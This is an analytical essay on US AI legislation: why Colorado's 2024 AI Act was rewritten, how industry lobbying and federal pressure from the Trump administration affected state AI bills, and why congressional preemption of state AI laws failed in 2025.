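The first votes were much closer than the last. LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024) records a 23–11 Senate vote on May 3, 2024. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports a 41–22 House vote, with about half a dozen Democrats opposed, and a later Senate vote of 28–7.

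### Four questions about an objection

Opponents can write identical letters whether the drafting flaw they cite is real or a pretext, but their behavior should differ once legislators start changing the text.

| Question | If the flaw is real | If it is a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Did supporters concede the flaw? | People who want the law to work admit the problem | Supporters deny it, or concede it only under threat |
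| Did opponents offer a cure? | They propose wording that keeps the duty and fixes it | They propose deleting the duty, or propose nothing |
| Did they accept the law once cured? | Opposition drops | Opposition stays as strong as before |
| Did specific objections persist across versions? | An objection lasts until legislators fix the problem, then goes away | New objections replace the ones legislators fix |

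Critics' responses to a repaired bill can only make it more or less likely that their drafting objections were sincere. Suppose, with invented figures, that sincere critics drop their opposition 70 percent of the time, because the rest find another real problem, and that insincere critics drop theirs 20 percent of the time. Continued opposition would then be about 2.7 times as likely from insincere critics as from sincere ones.

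A third possibility is that a company understands a duty but objects to what it would cost. That is an honest disagreement about policy, and it becomes a pretext only if the company presents it as a complaint about vague wording. Clarifying the duty would satisfy companies that object only to its wording, but not those that object to its cost.

Within a month, supporters of the 2024 law had promised to revise it. In a public letter of June 13, the governor, the attorney general and the law's main sponsor relayed companies' warning that "an overly broad definition of AI" and the disclosure rules could impose prohibitive costs (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). They planned to limit the law to the riskiest systems, put more of the burden on developers than on small deployers, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact.

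Rodriguez's signature matters most, since he had the least reason to find fault with his own law. But he may have signed to save the rest of it. About 200 business leaders had written to Polis about the law (Colorado Politics, 2024). By August 2025, Rodriguez was calling the demands for change "much ado about nothing" and saying that opponents just wanted "to kill my policy" (Axios, *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*, 2025).

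### A bill to help business that business opposed

Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 nine days before the 2025 session ended. The bill would have repealed the duty of reasonable care and the requirement to report to the attorney general, postponed the main duties to January 2027, and exempted more small companies (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025).

At the May 5 hearing, the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce testified against the bill. Bankers and two national technology groups asked for amendments. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, was neutral, and its lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, told the committee, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Rodriguez then asked the committee to kill his own bill.

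The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists five votes for the motion to postpone and two against. Both votes against came from Republicans, who wanted to keep a bill that would have weakened the law. Its failure left companies facing the stricter law, with nine months to prepare. A researcher who coded SB 25-318 as an AI regulation bill that the technology association opposed and a Democratic committee killed would mistakenly count that failure as a win for industry.

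There are good reasons to doubt the "90%" figure, because the bill also added duties. Deployers would have had to assess whether a system might break labor or privacy law, and to give consumers more information. The president of the Colorado Bankers Association complained that banks would have to notify customers whenever fraud software declined a payment. The text supports that complaint. It exempted anti-fraud tools unless they made consequential decisions, and it counted banking transactions among those decisions. The law applied only to systems that made or substantially influenced such decisions, so almost every tool the exemption covered was already outside the law.

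The technology association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, told Rodriguez that if her board had thought the bill an improvement, the association would have been "in an amend position". She asked for a delay to the end of 2026. Chief executive Seth Sternberg, another member of the task force that had studied the law, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch". These complaints are specific enough to be sincere, but an association that expected a better offer would also have reason to refuse. Polis strengthened that expectation hours later, when he and other leading Democrats, including Weiser and Senator Michael Bennet, asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027.

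According to *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025), an article sympathetic to the law, Titone used a filibuster to stop the last attempt to delay it. Because the law was already enacted, its critics needed a new bill to pass, so the rules and deadlines that kill most bills now protected the law.

### What the lobbying records add

Colorado's records are precise about when lobbyists took a position on a bill as well as what it was. Under a 2019 law, professional lobbyists must report a new position within 72 hours while the legislature is in session (Colorado General Assembly, *HB19-1248*, 2019). The entries below come from FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), which copy the state's data.

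| Client | On the 2024 law | On the 2025 bill to soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado Technology Association | Amending | Opposing |
| T-Mobile | Monitoring | Opposing |
| Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce | Opposing | Amending |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Amending | Amending |
| TechNet (technology companies) | Amending | Amending |
| Cigna (health insurer) | Amending, then monitoring | Supporting |
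| Consumer Reports | Supporting | Monitoring |
| Colorado AFL-CIO | Opposing, then amending, then monitoring | Monitoring |

Business never had a single position. The technology association sought to amend the original bill but opposed the one that would have softened it, while an insurer supported the softer version. The labor federation first opposed the law but later defended it. It may have initially feared that a weak law would undercut existing civil rights protections, a concern that labor and consumer groups raised in a letter published by Consumer Federation of America (2024).

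The lobbying records need to be checked against testimony. The Denver chamber is listed as "amending", but its witness spoke against SB 25-318. A group listed as "opposing" may also think a bill is too weak, which is probably why an association of lawyers who represent workers opposed SB 25-318. Counting rows is misleading too, because IBM appears eight times, once for each lobbyist or firm, while Google appears once.

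Dates can rule out some influence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association registered its opposition to SB 24-205 on May 24, 2024, a week after Polis signed it. But AFSA (2024), a lenders' association, attached a list of industry letters sent to the sponsors that April and May, so legislators had heard many of the complaints before they voted.

The most common position among large companies was "amending", which resembles what the political scientist Conley, in *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?*, calls constructive lobbying. A constructive lobbyist offers to help pass a bill in a preferred form instead of trying to kill it, which reassures legislators about the lobbyist's motives. Conley studied state laws on electronic waste from 2004 to 2013. Companies that had stopped making televisions accepted recycling duties if these were based on their current market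 share, while other manufacturers generally fought the bills outright. Of the 25 states where legislators introduced such bills, 20 passed one, and 13 of those laws used the market-share rule.

This suggests that asking for changes works better than opposing everything, but legislators may have preferred the market-share rule anyway. Counting states instead of bills also hides delays, since opponents who held off a law for five years would appear to have lost.

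The claim that lobbying in Colorado was constructive needs testing, because requested amendments can either keep a law's duties or remove them. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), presented to the task force in December 2024, set out the requests of the technology association, TechNet and the state chamber. They asked for narrower definitions, a chance to correct violations before enforcement, a later start and "clarifications" to the duty of care. These were real proposals to fix the law, and most of them would have left it standing.

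### The August deal

Polis put the AI law on the agenda of a special session called mainly to fix the budget. Legislators introduced four rival bills. Rodriguez and Titone's would have rewritten the law around disclosure, two others would have repealed nearly all of it, and the fourth would have narrowed it to employment and public safety. More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios analysis that Simon cites.

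On Sunday, August 24, Democratic leaders told colleagues they had the framework of a deal. By Monday morning, the deal was failing because of a dispute over liability. Rodriguez's bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which lets a claimant collect the full amount from either company, whatever its share of the blame.

Suppose a court awards $100,000 to a tenant whom a landlord's screening software wrongly rejected, and finds the landlord 80 percent at fault and the software company 20 percent. Under joint and several liability, the tenant could collect all $100,000 from the software company, which would then have to recover $80,000 from the landlord. If the court divides liability by fault, the software company owes $20,000. Better drafting cannot satisfy both the landlord and the software company, because a rule that reduces what one pays increases what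 the other pays.

Businesses were divided over liability. Rodriguez told the Senate that "business, consumer protection advocates, labor and educators came together", but that large technology companies rejected the liability (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The Business Software Alliance, which represents software developers, told reporters that the deal "fell short" (Alamosa Citizen, 2025). *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* (Andrews, 2025) quotes a lawyer who thought an earlier bill, SB 25-318, had failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who was responsible for a model after its release. Loren Furman, the head of the state chamber, said of her members, "not everyone agrees".

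According to Simon, Rodriguez had removed protections that shielded companies from liability in some circumstances, then withdrew the whole liability provision, but too late to save the deal. If liability had been the only obstacle, withdrawing the provision should have revived the talks. It didn't, which supports Rodriguez's view that the companies preferred the old law with a delay to any new one. But this evidence is not strong, because he withdrew the provision within hours, when people in the building were tired and angry.

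Rodriguez cut his bill down to one change, moving the law's start date to June 30, 2026. Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025) called this a victory for the industry. Simon called it a victory for the law, since the law's supporters had already offered a three-month delay and opponents got less than two months more. The Colorado Sun (2025) notes that nearly all the votes against the delay came from Democrats. One of those Democrats was Titone, who took her name off the bill and accused technology companies of refusing to accept any liability.

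### Provision by provision

Comparing the texts gives the most direct test of the objections.

| Provision | 2024 law | SB 25-318, as introduced | SB 26-189, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Make a consequential decision, or are a substantial factor in it | Much the same, with more exceptions | Process personal data and "materially influence" such a decision |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Repealed | No |
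| Impact assessments | Yes | Kept, with more to assess | No |
| Time to correct a violation | None | None in the official summary | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Rule for sharing liability | None | None | Courts divide fault under existing discrimination law |

The definition of high-risk systems is the strongest candidate for a real drafting flaw. In their June 2024 letter, supporters conceded that it was too broad. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which included supporters and opponents, reported in its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) that concerns about the term "consequential decisions" were valid, though it found firm disagreement over "substantial factor". Opponents offered new wording, and the bankers' complaint shows that one attempted fix made the problem worse.

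But companies later accepted a definition that is broad in a different way. The 2026 law covers any technology, AI or not, that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, if that output materially influences the decision. It exempts organizations that comply with certain other laws. Breadth seems to have mattered less once the duties became lighter, as the size threshold seems to have in California's SB 53.

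The dispute over the duty of care was mostly about policy. The task force listed the duty among the points of firm disagreement, and some members doubted that the law should keep it at all. Industry groups asked for clarifications, and about four months later Rodriguez offered to repeal the duty outright. If the duty had been the technology association's main objection, the association should have welcomed SB 25-318 or at least tried to amend it. It did neither, so its objection fails the test of whether an opponent accepts a bill once the objection is cured. TechNet was more consistent and asked for amendments both times.

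Members of the task force disagreed about when a company should have to do an impact assessment, and thought they could settle this with more time. SB 26-189 instead removed the assessments, along with the risk management program. Legislators could have changed the timing without abolishing the requirement, so cost is a better explanation than drafting.

The request for time to correct violations stayed the same for a year and a half. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) had a 60-day period for this, and Champoux's slides asked legislators to "restore" it. The request ended when they did, as one would expect if the objection was sincere, though the objection was about leniency and not unclear wording.

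Two general complaints are less convincing. The US Chamber of Commerce told Polis in 2024 that legislators had rushed the bill, which took four weeks. SB 26-189 took only 11 days, although months of private negotiation preceded it. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's *SB24-205 Opposition Testimony* (2024) warned of a "patchwork of state legislation", but any state law adds to a patchwork, including the law that industry negotiators endorsed in 2026.

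### The lawsuit came after the agreement

The working group that Polis convened in October 2025 included technology companies, consumer advocates, and civil rights and labor groups. On March 17, 2026, he announced that its members unanimously supported a new framework. The framework dropped audits but kept consumer notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026).

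Elon Musk's company xAI sued the next month. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes six claims, focused on free speech and equal protection. xAI argues that building an AI model is a form of expression. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Cole's *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that Weiser agreed that same afternoon not to enforce the law for the time being, and that the judge approved the agreement.

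xAI's suit cannot explain why the duty of care disappeared, because Rodriguez had offered to repeal that duty a year before xAI sued, and the working group had published its framework weeks before the suit. The suit may have helped the replacement pass so easily. An earlier threat of litigation could also have influenced the private talks, and so could President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, which singled out Colorado.

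The suit also provided a small test of what companies wanted. After April 24 the 2024 law was frozen and the federal government was on their side in court, so a company that wanted no law at all could have fought the replacement and hoped to win the case. Some technology companies pressed for changes, but supporters warned that amendments would upset the compromise, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). Only seven legislators (one senator and six representatives) voted against the bill on final passage. This evidence counts against the claim that the industry's objections were only a pretext.

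### What each explanation can account for

Poor drafting helps explain why the law was open to attack, but it explains much less about what the legislature removed. If the definitions had been the real problem, legislators could have fixed them and kept the assessments, the risk programs and the duty of care, which were the parts that cost companies most. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists all three among the protections lost and adds that many industries likely to use these systems are exempt from what remains.

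Business opposition is the better explanation for those losses, but it worked slowly and was partly self-defeating. Companies twice rejected changes that would have lightened the law, in May and August 2025. They eventually got a lighter law than Rodriguez had first offered, perhaps because their influence grew. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce claimed to have defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed in 2026, according to Axios (2026).

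Governor Polis also shared the business opponents' doubts from the start. He asked for changes on the day he signed the law, endorsed the delay, called the special session and chose the forum for the final talks. Without his involvement, Rodriguez, who controlled the Senate's calendar as majority leader, could probably have let the 2024 law take effect. But Polis might have settled for better definitions if businesses had not organized against the law.

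Rodriguez's comments are consistent with both explanations. He told CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the 2024 law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of" his time. Nine days earlier, he had told a committee that the money spent on the issue could have built the Capitol a new wing (Westword, 2026).

The working group met in private, as Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes, so the most important bargaining over the law left little public record. The group's drafts would show when consumer advocates gave up the impact assessments and whether they got the right to human review in exchange.

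## How much did federal pressure hold back state AI bills?

In Colorado, the federal government went to court only after the negotiators had agreed on a replacement law. In several other states, federal officials intervened while legislators were still considering a bill, and some sponsors blamed the officials when their bills failed.

People use "federalism conflict" for three things. A legislator may doubt that a state law would survive in court, because a federal statute displaces it or because it violates the Constitution. A legislator may prefer one national rule as a matter of policy, even if the state's law would be valid. Federal officials may press a state to drop or weaken a bill, with or without a threat.

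If legal doubt stopped a bill, it should appear in lawyers' advice and affect similar bills whoever sponsors them. If a preference for national rules stopped it, that preference should predate any contact from federal officials. If federal pressure changed the outcome, the bill should stall or be narrowed after the contact, in the way the officials wanted.

A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive AI framework in September 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). That request alone doesn't mean they want a federal law to displace their own states' laws.

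### The patchwork argument

The policy case for one national rule is that a company selling the same AI model everywhere would otherwise face differing state requirements. Small companies would suffer most because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of compliance. In a post that The Capitolist quoted, President Trump argued that no company could get "50 approvals" every time it wanted to do something.

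Hayden tested this claim by reading 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 (12 percent) contained rules specifically for companies that develop or use AI, and those 33 came from 12 states. Many of the others funded research or training.

Counting laws can't settle the patchwork argument, because twelve states with conflicting rules could cause more trouble than fifty with identical ones. State rules for frontier models are fairly similar. Utah's HB 286 closely followed California's SB 53, and Model Republic, a newsletter that supported the Utah bill, notes that both could be harmonized with federal rules on reporting incidents. State laws on companion chatbots differ more. Babwah Brennen found that Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. The patchwork complaint is therefore stronger for chatbots than for frontier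 models, even though the administration fought state laws on frontier models and mostly let states legislate on chatbots.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed his order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Members of Congress had proposed bills to preempt state AI laws, but none had passed.

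The order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws, and threatened to restrict broadband funds and other grants to states that had them. *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the order covered laws, not pending bills.

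The administration did little of this in the months when most legislatures were meeting. In mid-June, Levy reported no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. By then the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado but had not filed one itself. In July the administration made a proposal against state AI laws on ideological grounds and named the Colorado law, which legislators had already replaced (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

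In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting another xAI suit, this one against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the government give its view without becoming a party. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and this ban arguably protects both. The separate task force that the department announced in November coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

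Legislators who met in early 2026 could not know how far the administration would go, and a threat to withhold money can work even if nobody carries it out.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 is the best-documented case in which the White House opposed a state AI bill. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, wanted developers of the most powerful models to publish safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments (Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026)). According to a summary by the advocacy group Better Utah, the bill has the same $500 million revenue threshold and incident-reporting deadlines as SB 53.

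The table combines the legislature's action list, as copied in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), with what reporters learned about the White House.

| 2026 | In the Utah House | From the White House |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Committee approves a revised text, 8–0 | |
| About February 1 to 15 | | Officials urge Fiefia not to move the bill forward |
| February 5 | The House "circles" the bill | |
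| February 12 | | Memo opposing the bill |
| March 3 | The bill goes back to the Rules Committee | |
| March 6 | The House files it with the bills that did not pass | |

According to the official dates, the White House sent its memo on Utah's HB 286 a week after the House circled the bill (set it aside on the calendar until members take it up again), so the memo can't have caused that step. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead reports that the White House sent the memo days before the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle the bill.

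Earlier phone calls might have influenced Snider's move to circle the bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on February 15, cited an anonymous source who described several conversations between White House officials and Fiefia over the previous two weeks. The first may have come before or after February 5. Its date and any explanation Snider gave for circling the bill would be more useful than another copy of the memo.

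The memo could still explain why the House never returned to the bill. Circling is often temporary. The Utah Senate circled another of Fiefia's bills on March 4 and took it up again the next day, while HB 286 stayed circled for almost four weeks. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) consists of a single sentence from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo cites no law, so it is evidence of pressure but not of whether the bill would survive in court.

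Fiefia blamed the memo for the lack of a vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion "to doom" it. Both had reason to blame Washington instead of the Utah leaders whose help they would need the following year.

Most of the other explanations are weak. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2026) put HB 286's net cost at about $160,000. The House had time to pass Fiefia's other AI bill, on companion chatbots, by 68–1 on February 20, according to PRIA's *H.B. 438* (2026). Poor drafting is also an unconvincing explanation, because the committee approved HB 286 unanimously and the White House reportedly suggested no changes.

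It is harder to rule out that House leaders simply agreed with the White House. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the White House's concerns, because the bill would tell the federal government what to do on national security. Republican leaders also worried that rules on AI development could drive companies abroad. But Schultz made these comments after the memo arrived, so he may have taken the argument from it.

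HB 286 might not have become law even without the pressure. On March 5 the Senate rejected Fiefia's chatbot bill, 12–15, although the administration had said it would accept state laws on child safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that HB 286 had a 40 percent chance of becoming law without federal pressure and a 5 percent chance with it. The pressure would have raised its chance of failure from 60 to 95 percent, so the probability that the pressure caused the failure would be at least 37 percent (35 ÷ 95). The pressure is much more likely to have prevented a House vote on HB 286 than to have kept it from becoming law, since the House had been so willing to pass the chatbot bill.

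### An admission in Tennessee, a feud in Florida

Tennessee has the clearest link between federal pressure and a change in a bill. Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, had proposed safety and transparency rules for AI developers, with extra protections for children. On March 24 he praised the bill before one committee, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. On April 7 he told another committee that the White House had called that morning and that he was deleting parts of the bill at its suggestion. He said the remaining text would regulate "only chatbots", Axios reported in another *Scoop* (2026).

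Yager's statement comes close to passing a smoking-gun test. Few legislators would invent a story that made them look less independent, and he made the change on the same day as the call. In Nebraska, Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 also shrank to cover only chatbots after White House officials spoke to lawmakers there, but Storer did not publicly explain why.

The evidence from Florida is weaker. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots. The state Senate passed it, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to a vote. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff in February about opposing the bill.

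Perez said he shared the administration's view that AI regulation was a federal matter. A source close to House leadership told The Daily Signal that Perez had opposed the bill before the White House contacted him. States Newsroom described the House as staunchly opposed to most of DeSantis's ideas. When DeSantis called a special session in April, the Senate passed the measure again, but Perez declined to take it up because nobody had filed a bill before the session began (The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). Either the feud or Perez's own views could have been enough to stop the bill, so it would probably have failed without federal pressure.

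In Missouri, legislators raised the threat to broadband money themselves. Senator Joe Nicola had proposed making the owners and operators of AI systems responsible for harm the systems cause. Two fellow Republicans slowed the floor debate by citing the order and the possible loss of federal funds. Mitchell puts the amount at almost $90 million, and MultiState puts it at $900 million. Nicola replied that Texas had passed AI laws without losing money, then phoned the White House. An official there told him that the bill was too broad and some penalties were "a bit steep", and he began an eleventh draft.

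Fear of losing federal broadband funds also influenced Democrats. In Virginia, where they controlled the legislature, it was part of the reason they tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. That fear could have been anything from a decisive reason to a convenient excuse, and finding out would require checking the bills one by one.

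On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

### North Carolina's committees

Two North Carolina AI bills could easily be mistaken for bills that the order held back. HB 934 would let people sue over harmful deepfakes and protect AI developers from some liability when professionals use their products. SB 735 would make developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Both were still in committee in September 2026, and neither chamber had voted down either bill.

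For *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues studied how North Carolina makes AI policy. They interviewed nine members of the governor's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released a roadmap in July 2026. They also analyzed 49 documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina, using AI models to suggest codes that human researchers checked.

Trump's order cannot have been the original reason these bills stopped, because SB 735 last moved in March 2025 and HB 934 in May 2025, at least seven months before he signed it. The order could only have discouraged legislators from reviving them.

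The interviewees emphasized divided authority, mostly between the governor and the legislature. The governor can order agencies to list their AI systems, but creating a right that citizens can enforce in court requires a statute. Interviewees also cited federalism as a difficulty, because a statute has to survive legal challenges, including federal ones. One member called litigation one of the two big challenges for AI, and another recalled trouble defining high-risk data. Some doubted that general rules could fit the technology at all.

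Gaikwad and colleagues consider several other explanations. Limited staff and money may have made binding rules too hard to administer. The state's AI policy may be partly symbolic, reflecting vendors' influence or the state's hopes for economic growth. The roadmap may be a planned first step, with laws to follow in 2027, or a way of putting them off. Visible oversight may also create public trust before people have any way to challenge a decision, which could make legislators feel they have already dealt with AI.

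The interviews are better evidence about the roadmap than about the bills. All nine interviewees sat on an executive-branch advisory body, and the study did not interview the committee chairs who held HB 934 and SB 735 in their role as chairs. Because the interviews took place in 2026, the answers may also reflect events after the bills had stalled.

### Testing for an effect across the states

If the order held bills back generally, states should have enacted fewer in 2026 than in 2025. The drop should also be larger where the federal government had more leverage through money, party loyalty or the subject of the bill. Babwah Brennen's counts allow a rough test.

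| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted by July 1 | 121 | 109 |
| States with at least one new AI law by July 1 | 39 | 29 |
| States enacting laws on companion chatbots | 2 in the whole year | 14 by July 1 |
| States enacting safety duties for frontier developers | 2 in the whole year | None by July 1, though Illinois legislators had passed a bill |

The number of laws fell by 10 percent, and the number of states enacting them fell by 26 percent. Part of the drop in states comes from the legislative calendar. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so they could account for up to four states of the ten-state drop. Ten other states without a new law were still in session on July 1. One of them, California, enacted several AI laws that autumn, bringing the total to at least 30 states.

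Party control explains little about which states acted. AI laws passed in 61 percent of the states where Republicans controlled the governorship and both chambers (about 14 of 23) and in 69 percent of those where Democrats did (about 11 of 16). Two more Republican states passing laws would have closed the gap. Four of the 11 states with divided government also passed laws, a lower rate than under either party. Ordinary gridlock is one possible reason.

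The broadband data fit slightly better, but not reliably. On July 1, states without a new AI law had an average of $920.9 million in broadband funding at stake, and states with one had $742.2 million. Moving California into the second group changes the averages to $873.7 million and $779.6 million, which removes almost half the difference. Babwah Brennen's article swaps these last two figures, since adding a state as large as California raises the average of the group it joins.

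The pattern that best fits an effect of the order is the subject of the bills. Eight Republican-led and six Democratic-led states adopted chatbot laws, which could qualify for the order's child-safety exemption. In the Republican-led states where the White House intervened against rules for frontier developers, those rules failed or were removed from the bills. But chatbots were attracting attention before the order, and broad laws against algorithmic discrimination were already in trouble in Colorado.

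A before-and-after count can't detect federal pressure on frontier bills, because no Republican-led state enacted safety duties for frontier developers in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Utah's unanimous committee vote suggests that one might have done so in 2026 without that pressure. Illinois, a Democratic state, passed its bill almost unanimously, and the sponsor dismissed Trump's threat.

Failure rates are also a limited measure of the order's effect because they were already high. About 91 percent of the private-sector bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 count failed before the order existed, so the rate could have risen by only nine points even if the order had stopped every similar bill in 2026.

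The counts also miss bills that sponsors narrowed or never introduced. If Tennessee's chatbot bill became law, it would count as evidence that federal pressure had failed, even though the White House had succeeded in removing the part it opposed. Comparing versions of each bill would catch those that were narrowed. Comparing 2027 with 2025 would also be fairer than the comparison above, because Texas and the other three absent legislatures will be back in session.

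## Why did AI bills fail in national legislatures, including ones that industry wanted?

President Trump issued his December 2025 order on state AI laws as a fallback, after his allies in Congress tried twice that year to block those laws by statute and had to drop the proposal both times. A statute would have bound the states directly, and several of the largest technology companies wanted it to pass. If industry decides what happens to AI bills, companies should be able to pass the ones they like as well as stop the ones they dislike, so these defeats are a test of that claim.

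An ordinary bill's failure is weak evidence against the claim that companies decide the outcome, because Congress passes so few bills. The 2025 proposals are more informative because their supporters attached them to bills that leaders were determined to pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a provision would survive 80 percent of the time if companies decided the outcome and 40 percent if they didn't. The chance of removal would then be 20 percent if companies decided and 60 percent if they didn't, so its removal would count 3 to 1 against the claim.

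Even that result would concern only companies' power to get a law passed. Opponents of a bill need to win at only one stage, so companies too weak to get a ban on state rules passed could still be able to block a federal safety law.

### A moratorium inside a tax bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their party's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI models or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215–214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

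Republicans used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority without first needing 60 votes to end debate. The procedure excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental to their purpose. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money.

AI companies disagreed about the moratorium. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pressed for it, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in a newspaper article. Musicians' groups also opposed it because they wanted to keep state laws such as Tennessee's 2024 ban on AI imitations of singers' voices.

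Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shared the musicians' concern. On June 29 she agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition would let companies challenge nearly all of them. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to delete it.

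### What the 99–1 vote hides

Cruz voted to delete his own proposed moratorium. Once the deal with Blackburn collapsed, the moratorium's supporters expected to lose, and voting to keep it would have gained them nothing while giving opponents a vote to use in advertisements. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The amendment to delete the moratorium needed 51 votes if everyone voted, and Democrats and their independent allies had 47. According to Fox News, Republicans Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin worked together to block the original proposal. Their votes would have brought the total to 50, and a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. A fourth Republican vote was enough to delete it, so the final tally could reflect real objections from as few as four Republicans or as many as 52.

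Republican leaders also had to protect the rest of the tax bill. They held 53 seats, so with the vice president breaking a tie they could lose only three of their own members, and they lost exactly three. One was Tillis, the only senator who had voted for the moratorium. Losing one more vote over the moratorium would have defeated the entire bill, so the leaders had good reason to drop it even if most Republicans liked it.

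The best evidence that many of the 99 votes were not against preemption came later that year, when Cruz and House Republican leaders tried again to pass it.

### A second attempt, in the defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so members often try to attach stalled proposals to it. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported on November 19 that Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws. According to Axios, the drafts ranged from limited preemption to text that mirrored California's SB 53, and the leaders of both Armed Services committees were wary of including any of them. Those leaders write the defense bill and had little reason to risk it over a subject that belongs to other committees.

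By early December the attempt had failed. According to the aggregator Particle.news, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise cited a lack of consensus, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune signaled that the Senate did not have enough support. Because Scalise favored preemption, his admission is more believable than the same words from an opponent. The Center Square's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* listed Cruz and Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, among those still pushing for a moratorium.

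The preemption proposal lacked votes because some Republicans wanted to protect their states' laws and nearly all Democrats opposed preemption without a strong federal standard. This is another federalism conflict, but here the states' defenders stopped a federal bill. Lack of time can't explain the failure, because Congress passed the defense bill that same month without the preemption language. Lack of money can't explain it either, because Building America's Future, a group that supports Trump, ran a six-figure advertising campaign for a single national rule, and the super PAC Leading the Future ran its own campaign.

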